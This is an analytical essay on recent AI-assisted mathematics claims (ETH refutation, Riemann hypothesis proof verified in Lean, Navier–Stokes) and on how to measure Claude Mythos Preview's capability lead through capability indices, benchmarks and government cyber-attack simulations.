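OpenAI asked Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams to organise a public examination of the result. They are about as well qualified as anyone, since two of them proposed the hypothesis and the third doubted it. They have warned that their involvement doesn't certify the claim. Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers.

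By 28 November, the three had published no verdict and set no date for one, according to Novaknown. They had proposed an online meeting before the end of the year and were asking other researchers what form it should take. No person had yet confirmed either company's proof.

A month is not long for a result of this importance. László Babai's fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks are the same had been public for 14 months when Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it, which Babai repaired within days. Such an error is much less likely in a proof that Lean has checked, so the reviewers' main job is to decide whether the formal statement is right and to explain why the argument works.

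The best confirmation may come from simpler versions of the proof rather than the companies' papers. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted one within two days. In late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted another, which they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that it is only 18 pages long. If specialists read it and find no errors, the hypothesis is false, even if no one ever checks the companies' papers line by line.

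Mazor and Pass used GPT-6 Astra extensively to study the problem and explore approaches, but say the main ideas were their own. They also knew by then that a refutation was possible. Their paper therefore doesn't show that people would have found a refutation without AI, or that Astra could have found one alone.

### Why the Riemann proof is easier to trust

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, which no person could read.

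One day later, the nonprofit that develops Lean and a group that maintains Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. They ran several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. The number of checkers matters because Lean has had bugs before, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in programs written separately in different languages, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

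Outsiders confirmed the 17 million lines of Alpöge's Riemann hypothesis proof in a day, while the much shorter ETH proofs still have no human verdict after a month. The difference is mostly in the formal statements being proved. The definition of the Riemann hypothesis was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof, is one line long and was written by someone else, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. The companies had to write their own formal versions of ETH, which involves defining a computer and how to count its steps.

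The Riemann proof also does better on the first of the six questions. For years, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the result that would show AI mathematics had become formidable. Sceptics therefore have a weaker case than with other open problems for saying that the model happened to find one that suits AI. In 2024, one person bet that a proof would appear by the end of 2026, and won $200.

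The human contribution was much larger than in Anthropic's account of ETH. Alpöge is a number theorist who had worked with Claude for months. He writes that he had combined two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude towards the real problem, after which it "far outpaced" him. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. So this is strong evidence of what a leading specialist can do with Claude, but much weaker evidence of what Claude can do for someone who doesn't know where to look.

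### Demonstrations that report the failures

Anthropic has also published a more modest result about the Riemann zeta function, which the Riemann hypothesis is about. By Anthropic's account, Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound related to it.

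The whole effort took 31 million output tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at Astra's price. Because Anthropic reported the failed ideas, we know the model needed persistence and a second prompt. The human contribution was small and required no expertise. Without those details, the same result could have looked like a sudden insight or the work of a team of number theorists.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős fixes its list of problems in advance and publishes the failures. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%) on a fixed budget, and reportedly 5 (7%) across all attempts. Those attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or more than $44,000 per solved problem.

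Astra solved five of the 68 problems and failed on the other 63, even with a great deal of computing. A press release about only the five solutions would have been accurate and impressive, but it would have left out the failures. The full record also provides a baseline for later models. If Astra's successor solves 15 of the same problems on the same budget, that will be a measurable gain, whereas solving one more famous problem would not show how much better a model is.

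OpenAI's 6 October release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model falls somewhere in between. Hundreds of results are much harder to dismiss as luck than one. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that those without them could contain errors. But we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the model tried. Solving the 372 problems in Samoilova's report would be a 74% success rate if the model tried 500, but below 1% if it tried 40,000.

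### Navier–Stokes and disputes over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For well over a century, mathematicians wondered whether a smooth flow could develop a *singularity*, a point where the equations predict infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that this can happen. The company described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026).

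OpenAI spent about 300 billion output tokens, roughly 21,000 times as many as Anthropic reported for ETH. It began on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later connected to work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Five days later it had a proof that Lean accepted. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced solutions to several closely related problems 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. They had help from various AI models, including OpenAI's.

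OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. Buckmaster disputes parts of the company's account of the episode, and TNW has found no independent account of the private conversations involved.

Even if OpenAI is right, the rumour was valuable. A company that hears a famous problem has probably been solved knows that a solution is within reach, and can justify spending $15 million on computing in a week to find it. Both teams also relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba, according to Quanta Magazine. The proof shows that the model could complete the remaining work at enormous expense, but not that it would have chosen the problem or found the starting point.

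Similar disputes arise outside mathematics. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a Copenhagen group replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the fourth question matters more than the others, because Claude started with much of what it was credited with helping to discover.

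Software is usually simpler to judge. When developers use AI to port a program to another language, as they did in moving the JavaScript tool Bun to Rust, the old version defines what the new one must do, and outsiders can run both. Nobody claims the result is a new idea. The main unknowns are how much of the new code people had to repair and whether it will be as easy to maintain as the old code.

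### Whether the ideas are new

A result can be new even if every idea behind it is old. Most human research also works this way, as when someone combines two known techniques to prove a new theorem. When people say that AI has become creative, they usually mean more than getting new results from old ideas.

In August 2026, one Epoch AI researcher had the impression that mathematicians considered AI's mathematical insights to be ordinary human ones. Epoch AI built FrontierMath Open Problems partly to find exceptions. It chose unsolved problems with a reasonable chance of requiring what people would recognise as a new idea, so that any solution would be worth examining for one.

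Experts' comments on particular proofs mostly fit that description. Yuen found that OpenAI's proof began where his 2016 paper stopped and used additional techniques to get past the limits of his approach. A good colleague might have done the same. The mathematician Melanie Wood told Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that ideas very similar to those in the points-on-a-plane result were already in the literature, and that the model hadn't credited them.

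Missing credits are discourteous, and they also make novelty harder to measure. A human author's citations show readers which steps are her own. If a model presents every idea as its own, only someone who knows the literature well can tell which ones are new, and there may be only a handful of such people for each problem. In August, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American (2026) that OpenAI should have to meet the same academic standards as everyone else.

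Epoch AI's summary predates the claims about Navier–Stokes, ETH and the Riemann hypothesis. Some experts have since changed their minds about how much AI can solve. Impagliazzo told AFP that AI now looks likely to do much or most of the solving, leaving people to verify and explain, perhaps only until next year. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said in mid-October, 35 days before the proof appeared, that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI.

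But a model can solve harder problems without producing more unusual ideas. The 18-page elementary refutation of ETH suggests that refuting it didn't require a vast new theory, and that people could have found the argument if they had tried the right approach. This is only weak evidence that the original idea was ordinary, because many great ideas look simple once someone has explained them.

Alpöge makes the strongest claim for a new idea. The proof needed a chain of transformations, and Claude proposed a chain far longer than a person would be likely to consider, with a length that grows with the size of the numbers involved. Alpöge writes that this step would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that there were tens of similar moments. He knows the subject far better than most people who comment on AI, but he works for Anthropic, was describing his own discovery, and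 admits that he published the argument before mastering all the mathematics around it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have suggested grading AI-assisted mathematics separately for autonomy and novelty, which would make these cases easier to compare. The ETH refutation would get a high grade for autonomy if Anthropic's account is accurate. The Riemann proof would get a lower autonomy grade because an expert steered it, but it might get a higher grade for novelty. The points-on-a-plane result would lose marks for novelty because it shared ideas with earlier papers.

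Nobody can yet judge with much confidence how novel the Riemann proof is. The kernel has verified all 17 million lines, but it can't identify the few that contain an idea. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify the argument enormously. Once they have a readable version, they can compare it with the literature to see how much of it is new.

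## One model judged by several measures: Claude Mythos Preview

It is hard to settle how much better one model is than the last, even when many people have measured it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and gave access only to selected partners for cyber defence. Competent analysts put it anywhere from less than one month to about seven months ahead of trend. They mostly agreed about the scores, but they combined different tests and compared the model with different predecessors.

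### Anthropic's slope ratio

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for a change of pace, Anthropic takes only those of its own models that beat its previous best. It fits one straight line up to a chosen breakpoint and another after it, then compares them:

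slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it

A ratio of 1 means the pace didn't change, and 2 means it doubled. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to about 4.3. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the pace rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4.

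The earlier slope is almost the same in both cases. The later one more than doubles because the second fit spreads the same jump over fewer months. Suppose a developer's best score rises by 15 points a year until its newest model lands 6 points above that line:

| Time from breakpoint to newest model | Points gained in that time | Points per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 21 | 21 | 1.4 |
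| 5 months | 12.25 | 29.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 months | 8.5 | 51 | 3.4 |

The jump is six points in every row, so the slope ratio is a poor measure of its size. The ratio also depends heavily on the release date. If the newest model had come out a month later with the same score, the ratio in the last row would drop from 3.4 to 2.3.

The distance from the old line is more stable. In the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through eight models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it:

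5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

This figure is also uncertain. Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure the model, and when a model scores near the top of an easy benchmark, a couple of faulty questions can change the estimate a lot. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and the method.

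### Eight months of progress in two

One essay multiplied the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by the highest slope ratio and got more than eight months of progress. Subtracting the two months that actually passed leaves an implied lead of about six and a half months, which is the figure comparable to Anthropic's five.

The remaining difference comes from the breakpoint. At 67.4 points a year, two months would bring a gain of about 11 points, but the two models are only 7 or 8 points apart on Anthropic's charts, which is roughly six months of progress at the old pace. Todd also counts about six months of progress in two months, or in three if a full release had taken another month.

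The essay then converted its eight months of progress into a time horizon. If horizons double every three months, eight and a half months of progress is nearly three doublings, which would take the horizon from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87. Todd expected about 40 hours, based on how closely earlier horizons had followed Anthropic's index. METR measured Mythos's horizon but could only say it was "at least" 16 hours.

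Conversions like these carry over every error in the index and add new ones. In November, Naam calculated that horizons estimated from ECI scores at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Anthropic's trend and the industry's trend

Anthropic's chart shows only Claude models. Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam converted the scores to Epoch AI's public scale and added other developers' models. Claude models had consistently trailed OpenAI's, but Mythos Preview was narrowly ahead. Naam therefore saw Anthropic catching up and no acceleration in AI as a whole.

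*How good is Mythos?*, a newsletter post from May 2026, reaches a similar result partly by another route. It estimates the model's public ECI score from benchmarks that Epoch AI uses and Anthropic had reported. This gives about 160.4, one month ahead of the leading models' trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few missing benchmarks gives 161.5, or two months ahead. Converting Anthropic's own score gives 161. (Todd had heard that an estimate of about 161 was slightly too high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI uses.)

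We can roughly separate the effect of the index from the effect of the comparison. Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 on the public index, where progress has averaged 14 points a year. If Mythos Preview would have scored 161, its lead changes like this:

| Index | Compared with | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | The trend in earlier Claude models | 5 months |
| Public | Opus 4.6 plus two months of normal progress | 3 months |
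| Public | The trend in all developers' leading models | 1 to 2 months |

Switching to the public index removes about two months of the lead, and including other developers removes at least one more month. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while the upper end of the public index depends more on mathematics. If so, both indices could be accurate for a model that improved most at coding.

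The industry's trend is better for judging whether AI progress sped up, since one company can catch up without setting a new record. Anthropic's trend is more useful for predicting the company's next model. Zvi prefers Anthropic's trend because Mythos Preview presumably shares the weaknesses that lowered earlier Claude models' ECI scores, so a high score despite them suggests that something changed. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, questioned whether Naam's conversion was meaningful at all.

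The choice of benchmark matters even more when an estimate uses only one. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model ten months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 93.9% after scores had been flat for nearly a year. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed more than half of the 82 that OpenAI had found faulty. Memorisation therefore probably contributed to the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the model beat the previous record by ten percentage points, but scores were rising so quickly that this put it only 1.2 months ahead of trend.

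The post also points out that it dates other models by their general release but Mythos Preview by its announcement, although the public still couldn't use Mythos Preview four weeks later. If the model had been generally released in June with the same scores, a lead of one or two months would have disappeared.

### Cybersecurity tests

The estimates for cybersecurity, the reason Anthropic gave for limiting access, are further apart. *How good is Mythos?* fitted a trend to each cyber benchmark with enough earlier results and found a median lead of 0.75 months, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end of its range. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI and found a lead of about seven months, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

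This is partly because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had an early checkpoint, which Epoch AI found was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April, and the seven-month lead applies to that version.

The tests also changed between May and June. *How good is Mythos?* treats CyberGym as the strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, in which case even a much better model could hardly have scored much higher. By June, researchers had released harder tests, and Mythos Preview's results on these account for much of its lead.

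Using the median also affects the estimate. If a model's leads on five tests are 0, 0, 1, 12 and 15 months, the median is one month and the mean is 5.6. The median is a good choice if the two large leads are probably errors, but a bad one if they come from the only tests hard enough to separate the models. Epoch AI had better tests and results for the version that partners used, so its estimate deserves more weight.

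The "seven months ahead" result applies mainly to turning a known software weakness into a working attack, which is what the benchmarks mostly measure. Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses, so it relied on public records. In April, reports of serious weaknesses across 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level, and in May they were 262% above it.

Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model use to the search, so the apparent leap may partly reflect spending. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses on that budget. Mythos Preview found just one minor weakness in curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

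### The first complete network attack

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the clearest evidence that the model crossed a threshold. AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts.

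The average share of steps completed rose from 50% to 69%, or about 0.8 logits. *How good is Mythos?* describes this as only slightly ahead of trend and notes that Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt. But Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an entire attack.

A simple calculation shows how close the two descriptions are, assuming that every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. A system that averages 16 steps would succeed at each step about 95% of the time and finish 22% of its attempts. One that averages 22 steps would succeed at each step about 98% of the time and finish 46%. On these assumptions, Opus 4.6 could already finish occasionally and had roughly a one-in-twelve chance of failing all ten attempts. Real steps differ in difficulty, and Opus 4.6 may have been stuck on a few late ones, but a modest improvement is enough to produce a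 first completion.

Ten attempts is also a very small sample. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have made all three completions by chance about one time in ten.

Later results make the crossing more convincing. GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts in May. It also completed AISI's second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Shah writes that the model seemed to have gained new abilities within a month. But according to Epoch AI, partners had been using the stronger version since April, and AISI had first tested the earlier checkpoint.

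Giving Opus 4.6 a hundred attempts or a larger token budget would still be worthwhile. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and an older model might also finish with more. AISI limits its claim to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

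AISI also tracks time horizons for cyber tasks, and it had already lowered its estimate of their doubling time from eight months to 4.7. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend, but it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

### Human research, model size and tools

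Anthropic attributes the gain to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. The public can't check this because Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, though it gave external reviewers more information.

Its other arguments are easier to assess. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, so Anthropic calculates that overall progress would be less than twice as fast. It thinks doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Todd cites an estimate that the real gain was closer to 1.6 times, which would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview must also have come from earlier, weaker models.

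Zvi emphasises the model's size. Mythos Preview is larger than the Opus models, and Todd infers that it may be about five times as large because it costs about five times as much. The larger size fits Anthropic's explanation if the human research made such a large model worth training. Such a large increase is hard to repeat with every new model.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the excitement over the model's time horizon. He argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that METR's tasks cover only software, and that much of the recent progress probably comes from harnesses and tools such as code interpreters.

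The low bar is a good reason to doubt that the model could do such work reliably. It is a weaker reason to doubt the size of the gain, since METR applied the same bar to every model. The objection about software is stronger, because the model's lead shrinks on the broader public index.

One of Anthropic's own tests partly supports the point about harnesses. With the standard harness, Mythos Preview made a piece of code run about 399 times as fast, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 reached 427 times, so changing the harness did more on that task than changing the model. But the harness doesn't explain why Mythos Preview's speedup was about twice as large as Opus 4.6's when both used the standard one.

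### Where later models fell

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on several important benchmarks. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.7 was one point above the old trend line, or a little under a month ahead, which is within the margin of error.

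thezvi takes this as further evidence that Mythos Preview's lead came from its size. It is weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's research, because nine days is too short for that, even allowing for earlier use inside the company.

Opus 4.7 didn't change the slope ratio either. The calculation includes only models that set a new record for Anthropic, so any number of weaker models could follow a jump without lowering the ratio.

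Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8, released in late May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one new model. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the tasks on CyScenarioBench, a test of end-to-end cyber operations, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Epoch AI calls the improvement over Mythos Preview modest. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5.

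On the public index, Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June and Fable 5.1 scored 164 in September. A line starting at GPT-5's score and rising 14 points a year gives about 162 and 165 for those dates, so both models were within a month of the industry's trend.

If Mythos Preview would have scored 161 in April, Anthropic's best score rose by only about three points in the next five months, half the usual pace. Even the lower of the two later slopes, 28.8 points a year, would have raised it to about 173 by September, assuming that points on the two indices are of similar size. The slowdown may not be real, because the score for Mythos Preview is an estimate and the interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166. But a score nine points below 173 is hard to reconcile with a lasting acceleration.
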